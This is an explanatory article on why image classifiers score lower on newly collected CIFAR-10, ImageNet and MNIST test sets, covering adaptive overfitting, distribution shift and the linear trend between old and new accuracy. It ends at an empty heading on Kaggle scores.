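# Why image classifiers lose accuracy on newly collected test sets, and whether the loss follows a straight line

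## What a test set measures and why a fresh one might give a different score

Image classification is the task of giving each picture one label from a fixed list, such as "cat", "ship" or "truck". Neural networks, which learn from examples, do it best. Developers feed a network a *training set* of pictures with known labels and adjust its internal parameters until its outputs match those labels. A large network can match them by memorising the pictures, so a good match is little evidence that it can label new ones. Developers therefore keep back a second collection, the *test set*, and report the share of those pictures that the network labels correctly.

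That share is the network's accuracy. Top-1 accuracy counts an answer as correct only when the model rates the true label most probable. Top-5 accuracy, common when the list of labels is long, counts an answer as correct when the true label is among the model's five most probable. The best ImageNet model of 2018 scored 83% top-1 and 96% top-5.

Researchers have long used test-set scores to predict how a model will do on new pictures of the same kind. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by repeating the steps that had produced two of the field's most popular test sets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Every model they tried scored lower on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

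### The assumption behind a test score

Few people care how a network does on 10,000 particular photographs. They care about the photographs it will meet later, and the test set stands in for those. To make this precise, suppose that a probability distribution $\mathcal{D}$ generates pairs of an image $x$ and its correct label $y$. The quantity of interest is the model's error rate over the whole distribution, called the population loss:

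$$L_{\mathcal{D}}(f) = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}[f(x) \neq y]$$

Nobody can compute it, so researchers instead compute $L_S(f)$, the fraction of wrong answers on a finite test set $S$. The two numbers agree, up to chance, if the images in $S$ are independent draws from $\mathcal{D}$ and the model $f$ does not depend on $S$. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018), in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, call this "arguably the core assumption underlying machine learning". If it holds, a second test set from the same distribution should give the same accuracy, up to chance.

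There is no formula for a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ such as "photographs of dogs". In practice, $\mathcal{D}$ is whatever a particular group of people collected by a particular procedure, so the details of that procedure matter.

### CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

CIFAR-10 dates from 2009 and contains 60,000 colour images of only 32 by 32 pixels, with 6,000 in each of ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Its makers took the images from Tiny Images, a collection of about 80 million pictures that another team had downloaded by entering roughly 75,000 nouns into search engines. The nouns came from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning, so that "Chihuahua" is listed under "dog".

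Search results are often wrong, so the CIFAR-10 team paid students by the hour to filter them. Each student took one class, checked the images filed under its name and narrower terms (for ships, these include cargo ship, ocean liner and frigate), and removed those that did not fit. Students also removed line drawings and pictures with two equally prominent objects, but kept images with odd viewpoints or partly hidden objects as long as the object was still clear. The team then checked every label itself, removed duplicates, and put 5,000 randomly chosen images per class into the training set and the other 1,000 into the test set.

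A random split of one pool comes close to the textbook assumption, but Recht and colleagues later judged about 800 of this split's 10,000 test images to be near-duplicates of training images. Most networks are 99% to 100% accurate on these near-duplicates, which raises their overall scores only slightly. If a model is 93% accurate overall and 100% accurate on the near-duplicates, solving $0.93 = 0.92a + 0.08 \times 1.0$ gives $a \approx 92.4\%$ on the remaining images.

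The classes also contain a more unusual mix of images than their names suggest. The most common search term for images in the airplane class is "stealth bomber", and "stealth fighter" is third. A new set of airplane pictures that were mostly airliners would be correctly labeled but have a different distribution from the original.

ImageNet is far bigger, with more than 14 million images in almost 22,000 classes. Most work on classification uses a subset that its organisers prepared for an annual competition, which began in 2010. Since 2012 that subset has had the same 1,000 classes, including 120 breeds of dog. It contains about 1.2 million training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images.

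Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) explain in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* that the organisers found candidate images by querying several image search engines with the WordNet synonyms for each class. They also added a word from the parent class ("whippet dog" as well as "whippet") and translated the queries into languages such as Chinese and Spanish. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, then read a definition of the class and marked the candidate images that contained the object. Several workers voted on each image. The required level of agreement varied by class, because people agree on "cat" much more readily than on "Burmese cat".

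According to *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020), each image's label in this procedure was the WordNet entry behind the search query, and workers validated that label instead of choosing one out of a thousand. Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 of the competition's test images and found five errors, which makes the labels 99.7% precise. Precision here means that the named object is in the picture. A photograph of a desk can be correctly labeled "mouse" and still show a keyboard and a monitor, which is one reason for reporting top-5 accuracy too.

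Researchers normally use a validation set to choose between versions of a model and a test set to get the final score. With ImageNet, they use the validation set for both. The organisers kept the test labels secret, and teams could get a test score only by sending a limited number of requests to a server. The validation labels are public, so anyone can score a model on them as often as they like, and most papers report that score. "ImageNet test accuracy" therefore usually means accuracy on the 50,000 validation images, which Recht and colleagues tried to replicate with a new set.

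Accounts differ on where those images came from. Russakovsky and colleagues say that the training, validation and test images all came from the same search across several engines. Recht and colleagues, citing a personal communication from Alex Berg, a co-author of the 2014 paper, say that the validation images came almost entirely from Flickr, while the training images came from Google, MSN, Yahoo and Flickr. If they are right, ImageNet's training and validation sets already differ somewhat in distribution, so even the original ImageNet scores do not quite measure accuracy on images from the training distribution.

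### How far chance can move a score

Even a perfect replication would not return exactly the old score, because a finite sample contains a few more or fewer difficult images by luck. For a model with true accuracy $a$ and a test set of $n$ independent images, about 95% of measured scores fall within

$$\pm\, 1.96\,\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

of the true value. The two sizes that matter most here are 2,000 images, the size of the new CIFAR-10 test set, and 10,000, the size of the original CIFAR-10 test set and of the new ImageNet one.

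| Number of test images | 95% interval at 50% accuracy | 95% interval at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | ±2.2 points | ±1.3 points |
| 10,000 | ±1.0 point | ±0.6 points |

The formula is an approximation. Recht and colleagues used an exact method, the Clopper-Pearson interval, which gives nearly the same range, 88.6% to 91.3%, for 90% accuracy on 2,000 images. The difference between scores on two test sets carries the uncertainty of both. At 90% accuracy, an old score from 10,000 images and a new score from 2,000 could differ by 1.4 points by chance alone.

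Chance cannot plausibly explain most of the roughly 8 points that typical CIFAR-10 networks lost, because with 10,000 images even a 99.99% confidence interval extends only about 2 points either way. The number of models tested adds less to this argument than it might seem to, because they were all tested on the same images, and an unlucky sample would have lowered all their scores together.

### A decade of scores on the same images

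The second condition, that the model must not depend on the test set, was the one that worried people before 2018. By then researchers had been competing on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet for most of a decade. A team would try several settings of a network's hyperparameters (choices such as the number of layers or the learning rate), score each on the test set and publish the best. Other teams then built on the published design and did the same. Information about the test images leaked into the choice of models, even though nobody trained on the images directly. Recht and colleagues wrote in 2018 that the research community could easily be designing models that work well only on one specific test set.

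*Adaptive overfitting* is inflated test accuracy that arises because people chose or tuned models by their scores on that same test set. It can happen without bad faith. Suppose 1,000 models all have a true accuracy of exactly 90% and their mistakes are unrelated. On 10,000 test images, their scores would scatter with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points, and the best would be about 91%. Anyone who reported that score as progress would be claiming a one-point gain that didn't exist. Real networks make many of the same mistakes, which shrinks the effect, while repeated rounds of tuning could enlarge it. Researchers have studied mathematically how much a test set can be reused before its scores become misleading.

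CIFAR-10 looked like the more exposed of the two. Its images are tiny, so almost any research group could train on it many times, and it was the second most common dataset at NIPS 2017, a leading machine learning conference.

The word "adaptive" is also used for a different practice, in which the choice of test images depends on a model. Suppose a researcher collects 50,000 new photographs, runs an existing network on them and keeps only the ones it gets wrong. The result is a *model-selected test set*. The network used for the selection scores zero on it by construction, and networks with similar weaknesses will also do badly. On a chart of old against new accuracy, this selection and adaptive overfitting would both look like a drop, but selection makes the new scores low, whereas adaptive overfitting makes the old scores too high. Recht and colleagues guarded against this kind of selection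 on CIFAR-10 by running no classifier on the new images until the collection was complete.

### When the pictures themselves change

A new test set can also differ from the old one because it comes from another distribution. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the training and test distributions. Test images from the training distribution are *in-distribution*, and the rest are *out-of-distribution*.

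A *natural shift* is a difference between sets of unmodified images that comes from their source, time, place or selection. For example, ImageNet's pictures of mobile phones date from the 2000s, and the phones in today's photographs look rather different. A model-selected test set of ordinary photographs is also a natural shift, but its selection rule targets a particular model. A *synthetic shift* is one that researchers make by altering existing images, for instance by adding random noise to every picture in the ImageNet validation set. Adversarial perturbations, which are small changes computed to make a network fail, are also synthetic.

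An experimenter who adds noise to images knows exactly what changed, but new photographs may differ from the originals in many small ways that nobody has listed. Recht and colleagues drew their images from the same sources as the originals and followed the original instructions, but they could not say which properties of the new images caused the drops in accuracy. They suspected the human labelling step, where the result can depend on who the annotators are, how the task looks on screen and how much it pays.

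### Three gaps, and how to tell them apart

Chance, reuse and a change in the data can all act together. Recht and colleagues separate them with a simple identity. Let $S$ be the old test set from distribution $\mathcal{D}$, and $S'$ the new one from a possibly different distribution $\mathcal{D}'$. Then for any model

$$L_S - L_{S'} = \underbrace{(L_S - L_{\mathcal{D}})}_{\text{adaptivity gap}} + \underbrace{(L_{\mathcal{D}} - L_{\mathcal{D}'})}_{\text{distribution gap}} + \underbrace{(L_{\mathcal{D}'} - L_{S'})}_{\text{generalization gap}}$$

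The adaptivity gap is the difference between the model's error on the old test set and its true error on the old distribution, which can come from both tuning and chance. The distribution gap is the difference between the model's true error on the old distribution and on the new one. The generalization gap comes only from sampling error on the new set, because no one has yet used that set to pick a model. Since $L$ stands for error, a drop in accuracy makes the left side negative. For example, a hypothetical model with 5% error on the old set and 12% on the new one has a total gap of −7 points, which might consist of −2 from the adaptivity gap, −4.5 from the distribution gap and −0.5 from the generalization gap.

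The total might equally consist of −6, −0.5 and −0.5. Only $L_S$ and $L_{S'}$ are measurable, so we can't divide up the total using a single model, except that sampling theory limits the size of the last term. Recht and colleagues therefore looked at many models from different years. They assumed, reasonably, that later models had been through more rounds of tuning on the same test set and so should suffer more from adaptive overfitting. If overfitting grows in this way, a plot of each model's new accuracy against its original accuracy should show diminishing returns. For example, if successive models gain 5 percentage points on the original test set, but 2 of those come from adaptation to that set, they gain only 3 on the new one, and the plot has a slope of 0.6. In the extreme case, new accuracy stops rising even as original accuracy improves.

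A change in the data can make the slope of new accuracy against old accuracy either greater or less than 1. If the new images double every model's error rate, a model at 90% accuracy falls to 80% and one at 95% falls to 90%. The 5-point gap between them becomes 10 points, so the slope is 2. If the new set instead matched the old one except that a tenth of its labels were wrong, models would keep roughly nine tenths of their accuracy, and the slope would be about 0.9 even without adaptive overfitting.

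A slope above 1 is therefore good evidence against growing overfitting as the main cause of a drop, while a slope below 1 would have left the question open. Even a steep slope cannot rule out a modest adaptive effect alongside a larger change in the data or, as Recht and colleagues acknowledge, an adaptive effect that lowers every model's accuracy by the same number of points. Testing for these effects would take images that the original makers had split off at random and hidden for years, so that the distribution gap was zero by design. Recht and colleagues knew of no such set for either benchmark. ImageNet's test set, whose labels are secret, comes closest, but competing teams had also scored models against it, though only a limited number of times.

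## 2018 to 2019: new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Because they had no hidden images from the original collections to test on, Recht and colleagues, a team of four at UC Berkeley and MIT, collected new images from the sources of both benchmarks. They built *replicated test sets*, which are made by repeating the original's sources, instructions and filtering as closely as possible. The team described CIFAR-10.1, its replica of the CIFAR-10 test set, in June 2018, and ImageNetV2, its replica of the ImageNet validation set, in 2019.

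### Building CIFAR-10.1

Tiny Images still contained many suitable pictures that were not in CIFAR-10, including some for every search term. To sample them in the same proportions as CIFAR-10, Recht and colleagues needed to know which search term had produced each CIFAR-10 image. Every CIFAR-10 image has an exact copy in Tiny Images, so they found the terms by matching pixels. They then kept the 25 most common terms in each class, for a total of 250 terms that account for more than 95% of CIFAR-10. Rarer terms might have made the new set harder, because a classifier gains little by learning a kind of picture that rarely appears in its training set.

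Two of the authors then divided the work as the original team had. Author A took the role of the paid students. For each search term, Author A viewed the existing CIFAR-10 images in a custom interface, then picked suitable pictures from the unused ones in Tiny Images, following the original instruction sheet. This produced about 9,000 candidates. Author B took the role of the researchers who had checked the students' work, and removed every picture that seemed unclear or broke the rules. Some of those rules leave room for judgment, so two other people would have chosen a somewhat different set.

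The team aimed for only 2,000 images, partly because CIFAR-10's creators may have already taken the clearest pictures for some keywords. A larger test set would then have needed more of the worse pictures that were left. In the end, "alley cat" was the only keyword for which Author A had to look through every remaining picture, and it makes up less than 0.3% of CIFAR-10.

The team drew a random sample from the approved candidates that closely matched the original's mix of search terms. For example, "tabby cat" accounts for 1.78% of the images in both sets, and "stealth bomber" for 0.94% of the new set and 0.92% of the old. The team then looked for near-duplicates by inspecting each new image's ten nearest neighbours, measured by pixel distance. They removed an image if it closely resembled another new image or anything in CIFAR-10, drew a replacement from the same search term, and repeated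 this until they found no more near-duplicates.

The first version had 2,021 images, and only 8% were ships because the team had left out rare search terms, most of which belonged to that class. A second version has 200 images per class. Weaker models score about 0.3 points higher on it than on the first, and the best model scores the same on both, so the shortage of ships had little effect.

### Building ImageNetV2

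ImageNet was harder to copy because its images came from live search engines and its makers had employed more than 49,000 crowd workers in 167 countries to filter them. Recht and colleagues took all their new images from the photo-sharing site Flickr, which they understood to be the source of nearly the whole validation set.

They searched for photographs taken and uploaded between 11 July 2012 and 11 July 2013, the year that began the day after the final data release for the 2012 competition. They didn't search the original period because ImageNet's makers might already have used most of its good pictures, and the new set could have included hard-to-spot near-duplicates of ImageNet images. Using a later period meant that the photographs might differ because of changes over time.

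Flickr can sort its results by relevance, "interestingness" or date. The team chose the upload date because the other two rankings might rely on classifiers trained on ImageNet. If they did, images that those classifiers recognise would rank higher, and the new test set would favour the models it was meant to test.

The team ran a separate query for each WordNet synonym for a class. They downloaded up to 100 images per class, expecting about one in ten to be usable. If a class had too few images, they widened the search in steps. They added a word from the parent class, raised the limit to 200 images, extended the period to July 2014, joined compound words ("dialphone" for "dial phone") and finally picked other search words by hand, including translations. The searches returned 208,145 candidate images.

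Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk then filtered the candidates. Each task showed a grid of 48 images, the definition of one class, and a link to a Wikipedia article about it. As in the original project, workers had to tick every image that contained the object, even if other things partly hid it, and leave out drawings and paintings. At least ten workers saw each grid.

Every grid also contained at least six images from the original validation set, three from the target class and three from a closely related one. The team put them in random positions, resized the images and disguised their web addresses so that workers could not easily tell old images from new ones. The same workers therefore judged both kinds of image under the same conditions.

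The tasks gave each image a *selection frequency*, the fraction of workers shown the image and a class who say that the image belongs to that class. If eight out of ten workers tick a photograph in the task for "English foxhound", its selection frequency is 0.8. A low value can mean that the picture is poor, that the class is hard to tell from similar classes, or that workers misunderstood the definition.

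The team needed this number because they could not reuse ImageNet's own filtering rule. The publications on ImageNet do not list how much agreement each class required, and they only outline the algorithm that set those levels. Even if the team had known the exact levels, the workers of 2018 might have been stricter or more lenient than those of 2010 to 2012. The team therefore used the planted validation images to measure how often the new workers selected old images, so that they could choose new images with similar selection frequencies.

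They did this class by class, because selection frequencies vary widely between classes. Images of "African elephant" tend to have selection frequencies between 0.8 and 1.0, while images of "nail" have much lower ones because many workers took the word to mean fingernails. For each class, the team sorted the planted images, at least 20 of them, into five bins of width 0.2 by selection frequency. They then filled the class's ten places in the new test set in the same proportions. For example, if ten of 20 planted images fell in the top bin, six in the next and four in the middle one, the new set would get five random candidates from the top bin, three from the next and two from the middle one.

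If a bin ran out of candidates, the team took images from the next higher bin, which should make the set slightly easier. This affected only 0.8% of the images. The finished set has an average selection frequency of 0.73, against 0.71 for the original validation images. But about ten votes on each of about 20 images give only a noisy estimate of how selection frequency is distributed across a whole class, and later work examined how that noise affected the new set.

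The team also removed near-duplicates, including bursts of pictures from a single event. Many images in the gymnastics class "horizontal bar", for example, showed the same scene at the 2012 Olympics. Finally, the team compared every chosen image with a random sample of validation images from the same class. They removed mislabeled, blurry and heavily edited pictures, and some that were correctly labeled but untypical. At one stage about half of the "great white shark" images showed museum models or statues, which are rarer in the original validation set, so they replaced some of them with pictures of live sharks. The team reached the final 10,000 images after 33 rounds of review.

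This last review depended on the authors' taste and could have introduced its own shift. To check, they saved every version of the dataset and ran models on the earlier versions after completing the last one. The review had raised a standard network's accuracy by about 4 points, so the drop would have been larger without it.

### How much accuracy the models lost

The team tested 34 models on CIFAR-10.1 and 67 on ImageNetV2, using published code or already trained networks where possible. Most of the models were convolutional networks, which pass small filters over an image to detect patterns such as edges and textures. AlexNet, from 2012, is an early example. ResNet is a later, widely used family, and the number after the name is the number of layers.

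| Benchmark | Model | Original accuracy (%) | New accuracy (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment (best) | 98.4 | 95.5 | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 93.5 | 85.2 | 8.3 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet (best) | 82.9 | 72.2 | 10.7 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 11.3 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 12.5 |

The best ImageNet model's top-5 accuracy fell from 96% on the original test set to 90% on the new one. The 2013 competition winner had scored 89% on the original data and the 2014 winner 93%, so Recht and colleagues estimated that the loss equaled about five years of progress.

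The ranking of the models hardly changed. On CIFAR-10.1, none of the 34 models moved more than four places, and on ImageNetV2, none of the 67 moved more than five. Many of these moves are probably due to chance, since neighbouring models often differ by less than the sampling error. A network picked for its high score on the old test set would still have been one of the best on the new images.

The better CIFAR-10 models lost fewer percentage points of accuracy, but their error rates grew by a larger factor. The best model's error rate rose from 1.6% to 4.5%, a factor of 2.8, while ResNet-110's rose from 6.5% to 14.8%, a factor of 2.3. In the 2018 tests, Recht and colleagues found factors from 1.7 for an AlexNet to about 3 for several of the stronger networks. Whether better models are also more robust therefore depends on whether robustness is measured by the drop in accuracy or by the relative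 increase in errors.

### The straight line and its limits

When the team plotted new accuracy against original accuracy, the models fell close to a straight line. This pattern is called a *linear trend*. The fitted lines, with all accuracies in percent, are

$$\text{CIFAR-10:}\quad \text{new} = 1.69 \times \text{old} - 72.7$$

$$\text{ImageNet:}\quad \text{new} = 1.11 \times \text{old} - 20.2$$

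The 95% confidence interval for the CIFAR-10 slope runs from 1.63 to 1.76, and for the offset from −78.6 to −67.5. For ImageNet, the slope interval is 1.07 to 1.19 and the offset interval is −26.0 to −17.8. Predicted accuracy varies much less than the offset does, because a steeper line needs a lower offset to fit the same points. For a CIFAR-10 model with 93% accuracy on the original test set, the steepest slope with the lowest offset gives 85.1% on the new one, and the shallowest slope with the highest offset gives 84.1%.

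ResNet-110 has an original accuracy of 93.5%, so the CIFAR-10 line gives $1.69 \times 93.5 - 72.7 = 85.3\%$. Its measured accuracy on the new images is 85.2%. ResNet-152 has an original accuracy of 78.3%, so the ImageNet line gives $1.11 \times 78.3 - 20.2 = 66.7\%$. Its measured accuracy on the new images is 67.0%.

Both of these networks were among the models used to fit the lines, so their agreement with the lines is weaker evidence. The two reports on CIFAR-10.1 allow a fairer check. Recht and colleagues fitted their 2018 line, $1.62 \times \text{old} - 65.5$, to 30 models. In 2019 they added five networks trained with AutoAugment, a method that learns from data how to distort training pictures. The 2018 line gives 93.9% for the strongest of the five, which scored 95.5%. The other four also scored above the line, each by less than a percentage point. The line therefore predicted the new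 models' accuracy well, and if anything it underestimated how much of their improvement would carry over to the new test set.

Some training methods raised accuracy more on the new images than on the original ones. Cutout, which blanks out a random square in each training picture, improved one network by only 0.12 points on the original test set but by about 1.5 points on the new one. The new test set is small, though, so 1.5 points is only about 30 pictures.

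The ImageNet line underestimates how well much weaker models do on the new test set. Recht and colleagues also tested Fisher vectors, a method from before convolutional networks became standard, which summarises hand-designed measurements of an image and passes them to a simple classifier. Their best Fisher-vector model fell from 35.1% on the original test set to 24.1% on the new one. The line gives $1.11 \times 35.1 - 20.2 = 18.8\%$, which is 5.3 points too low. Their weakest fell from 21.2% to 15.0%, but the line gives 3.3%. Below an original accuracy of about 18%, the line gives negative accuracies.

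A straight line in raw percentages can therefore only approximate the relationship over a limited range. The team got a better fit on the *probit scale*, which plots an accuracy $a$ at $\Phi^{-1}(a)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. This scale puts 50% at 0, about 84% at 1 and about 98% at 2, so it spreads out accuracies near 0% and 100% and never reaches either end. The team also sketched a simple model of image difficulty that would produce a straight line on probit axes.

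A straight line through two networks from the table, AlexNet and PNASNet, predicts the accuracy of the weakest Fisher-vector model better on the probit scale than in raw percentages. The line in raw percentages predicts about 6% on the new images, while the line on the probit scale predicts 14.5%, close to the measured 15.0%.

On the probit scale, the line through AlexNet and PNASNet has a slope of about 0.94, and the line through the best and worst CIFAR-10 models has a slope of about 1.04. The raw CIFAR-10 line is steeper mostly because good models crowd near 100% on the old test set, where they have little room to gain points. The raw slopes are still evidence against growing overfitting, but this makes them weaker evidence that better models cope better with the change in the data.

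### Three test sets from one pool of images

To see how much the choice of filter mattered, the team built two more test sets from the same Flickr candidates, in addition to MatchedFrequency, the set described above. For Threshold0.7, they drew ten images per class at random from those with a selection frequency of at least 0.7. For TopImages, they took the ten images in each class with the highest selection frequencies. The team reviewed all three sets by hand and removed incorrect images.

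| Test set | Average selection frequency | Average change in top-1 accuracy (points) | ResNet-152 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original validation set | 0.71 | – | 78.3 |
| MatchedFrequency | 0.73 | −11.8 | 67.0 |
| Threshold0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 | 75.3 |
| TopImages | 0.93 | +2.1 | 80.3 |

The average model scores about 14 points higher on TopImages than on MatchedFrequency, although both contain correctly labelled photographs from the same website, mostly from the same year. According to Recht and colleagues, 14 points is roughly the gap between the worst and best convolutional networks that came after AlexNet. An ImageNet score therefore depends as much on how strictly the test images were filtered as on which of those networks is used.

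"ImageNetV2 accuracy" could refer to any of the three sets. The dataset catalogue of TensorFlow, a widely used machine learning library, includes all three and loads MatchedFrequency by default.

The comparison proves that filtering can produce a drop of this size, but not that it did, because MatchedFrequency is the set with selection frequencies closest to the original's. If selection frequency fully captured how hard an image is, models should have scored about the same on the two. Instead, models match their accuracy on the original, which has an average selection frequency of 0.71, only once a new set's average reaches somewhere between 0.85 and 0.93.

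The team got the same result when they divided the old and new images into the five bins and measured accuracy in each. Models did worse on the new images in every bin, by 5 to 10 points in the lowest and highest bins and by about 20 in the middle ones. Either the new images are harder in some way that workers' votes do not reflect, or the measured frequencies are not quite comparable between the two sets.

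The results followed a straight line on all three sets, but the slope for top-5 accuracy on TopImages was unusually low at 0.88, with an interval from 0.81 to 0.91. This could indicate adaptive overfitting, but the best models score about 97% on that set and may simply have little room left to improve. The authors could not tell which explanation was right.

### The search for other causes

The team tested several other explanations, mostly on CIFAR-10, where training a network takes little compute. One was that developers had tuned their hyperparameters so closely to the old test images that other settings would suit the new ones better. Recht and colleagues retrained a VGG network, another common convolutional design, over a grid of seven learning rates, five levels of dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training) and five levels of weight decay (a penalty on large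 parameters). The best setting raised its accuracy on the new images from 85.3% to 85.8%, recovering 0.5 of the 8.3 points the network had lost. This is a generous estimate of what tuning can do, since they compared the settings on the new test set itself.

If the new images were noticeably different in kind, training a network on some of them should improve its accuracy on the others. The team added about 1,000 of the new images to the 50,000 training images, retrained the same network and tested it on the remaining new images. In two runs with different random splits, it scored 85.1% and 85.4%, against 84.9% without the extra images. The team took this as a sign that either there was no large shift or the network could not learn it. The test is not very sensitive, because the extra images made up only 2% of the training data.

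In 2019 Recht and colleagues trained networks to tell old test images from new ones. The best network was right 53.1% of the time, and its confidence interval included 50%, the score for guessing. The networks had only 3,200 images to learn from, so they could have missed a subtle difference, but they would probably have detected an obvious one, such as a change in colours or cropping.

Cross-validation tests more directly whether years of tuning on the old test images inflated scores on them. The team divided the CIFAR-10 training set into five parts of 10,000 images. They held out one part at a time, trained on the other four plus the original test set, and measured accuracy on the held-out part. If tuning had inflated the official scores, accuracy should have been lower on the held-out parts, but it was not. The VGG network scored between 93.5% and 94.0% on the five parts and 93.6% on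 the official test set, but 84.9% on CIFAR-10.1. Two stronger networks showed the same pattern.

The result on ImageNet was similar. The team held out five groups of 50,000 training images in turn and moved the validation images into the training set. A ResNet-50 reached a top-5 accuracy of about 92.6% on each group, compared with 92.5% on the validation set and 84.7% on ImageNetV2. This also suggests that, if the training and validation images did come from different websites, the difference had almost no effect on this model's accuracy.

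Cross-validation cannot fully settle the question of overfitting. Developers also choose hyperparameters that make a network train quickly and fit the training images well, and the authors noted that this could adapt the hyperparameters to those images too. The held-out groups are therefore less independent of past work than images nobody has used before.

The authors also looked at the CIFAR-10.1 images that every model got wrong and found them correctly labelled and recognisable. In a small trial, nine graduate students did no worse on the hardest new images than on the hardest old ones. The authors also tested whether a network trained to withstand adversarial perturbations would lose less accuracy on the new images. Its accuracy lay almost exactly on the line through the ordinary models, so this training gave no extra protection.

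The effects that the team could measure account for only about 1.5 points of a typical VGG network's 8.3-point drop in accuracy. Removing near-duplicates from the old test set accounts for about 0.6 points, retuning for another 0.6 and the shortage of ships for about 0.3.

### The authors' verdict

Recht and colleagues concluded that the drops came mainly from the distribution gap, meaning that their new images were slightly harder than the old ones and the models could not handle the difference. They found it "astonishingly hard" to reproduce the original distributions, and they mainly suspected the human labelling step. They also thought the results cast doubt on the models, since a reliable classifier should not lose 11 points on images from a careful attempt to repeat the original collection.

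This conclusion rests largely on ruling out other explanations. The ImageNet experiment shows that filtering strongly affects accuracy, but the team ran no similar experiment for CIFAR-10. They listed object size, unusual poses and photographic filters as possible reasons why the new images were harder, and left these for others to test.

They could not rule out one form of adaptive overfitting, in which every model loses about the same number of points. If test set reuse had inflated every CIFAR-10 score by exactly one point, a plot against the true accuracies would have the same slope of 1.69, with an offset of −71.0 instead of −72.7, and nobody could detect the inflation from the published line.

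However, it is not obvious why reuse would affect all models equally. AlexNet dates from 2012, before most researchers had begun tuning on ImageNet's validation images, yet it lost more points on the new set than the best network of 2018. If reuse had a noticeable and equal effect on all models, that effect would have to arise almost entirely in the first rounds of tuning and then stop growing.

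## 2019 onward: was reuse of the old test sets to blame?

The slopes above 1 that Recht and colleagues found are evidence against adaptive overfitting that grows as models improve, but not against a penalty that affects all models equally. In 2019 two teams tested for both using new data from the same distribution as the old test set, or a similar one. Others asked why reusing test sets had done far less damage than theory allows.

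### Why reuse was expected to do harm

Testing many models on the same images is fairly safe if the researcher fixes all of them before seeing any scores. For $k$ such models and $n$ test images, Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, give the standard bound on the chance that at least one score differs from the model's true accuracy by more than $\varepsilon$:

$$\Pr[\text{some score is off by more than } \varepsilon] \le 2k\,e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$$

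Setting the right side to 5% and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives $\sqrt{\ln(40k)/(2n)}$, which is of order $\sqrt{\log k/n}$. Because $\varepsilon$ depends on $k$ only through its logarithm, testing a hundred times as many models adds little to the possible error.

The bound no longer holds once the researcher uses earlier scores to design the next model, because that model then depends on the test images. The guarantee weakens to an error of order $\sqrt{k/n}$. For 10,000 images, the size of CIFAR-10's test set, the difference is large:

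| Number of models ($k$) | 95% bound if all are fixed in advance | $\sqrt{k/n}$, if each can depend on earlier scores |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.7 points | 3 points |
| 100 | 2.0 points | 10 points |
| 1,000 | 2.3 points | 32 points |
| 10,000 | 2.5 points | 100 points |

The last column leaves out a constant factor, so it shows how fast the possible error grows and only roughly how large it is.

Blum and Hardt also describe an attack that uses only scores to produce errors of this order on a task with two classes. The attacker submits $k$ lists of random labels, keeps those that score at least 50%, and takes a majority vote among them for each image. The remaining lists agree with the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these small advantages. With 10,000 images and 1,000 lists, about 500 lists remain, with an average score of 50.4%, and their majority vote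 scores about 57%. On new images, the vote is still no better than chance.

Nobody is known to have seriously attacked ImageNet this way, but researchers do something similar when they combine the changes that raised a score. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, advises organisers of repeated challenges to keep several test sets and to use each one only for validation after its round is over.

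### The lost MNIST digits

MNIST, which contains small grey-scale images of handwritten digits, is even older than CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Its makers prepared 60,000 test images in the early 1990s but released only 10,000, possibly because processing more was slow on the computers of the time. The other 50,000 were lost until Yadav and Bottou (2019) reconstructed them in *Cold Case*. Since nobody had used these digits to choose a model, they are close to the hidden test set that Recht and colleagues lacked.

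The original scans still existed in a larger collection from NIST, the US standards agency, but the exact steps for cropping, shrinking and centring them had been lost. Yadav and Bottou started from two paragraphs in a 1994 paper and a piece of old resampling code. They compared their results with the released training images and adjusted the steps until the images matched almost pixel for pixel. To check the copies, they tested LeNet-5, an early convolutional network, on the official test images and their reconstructions. Its error rate was 0.82% on the official images and 0.81% on the reconstructions.

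They then tested a range of models on the 50,000 recovered digits:

| Model | Error on official digits (%) | Error on lost digits (%) | Increase (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-nearest neighbours | 2.95 | 3.19 | 0.24 |
| Network with one hidden layer | 1.61 | 2.02 | 0.41 |
| Support vector machine | 1.47 | 1.80 | 0.33 |
| LeNet-5 | 0.82 | 1.08 | 0.26 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.41 | 0.51 | 0.10 |
| VGG-11 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.16 |
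| Best model (three networks combined) | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.08 |

Every model did worse on the lost digits than on the official ones, but by less than half a percentage point, and the ranking hardly changed. For k-nearest neighbours and the support vector machine, the same settings worked best on both sets. For the network with one hidden layer, the best size was 700 units on the official digits and 1,100 on the lost ones, but the networks in this range were too similar in accuracy to tell apart.

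Yadav and Bottou concluded that "testing set rot" exists but is far less severe than people had feared. Their figures may even overstate it, because the k-nearest-neighbours method lost about as much accuracy as LeNet-5 despite having very little room to adapt to a test set. The method labels a digit by looking up the $k$ most similar training digits, so $k$ is almost the only thing to tune.

About half of the official digits are consecutive images from only 48 writers, all Census Bureau employees with comparatively clean handwriting, so the set is also not quite a random sample of the original 60,000. Some of the gap could therefore come from who wrote the digits. Some could also come from chance, since the gap for LeNet-5 is 26 images in 10,000.

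### Public and private scores on Kaggle

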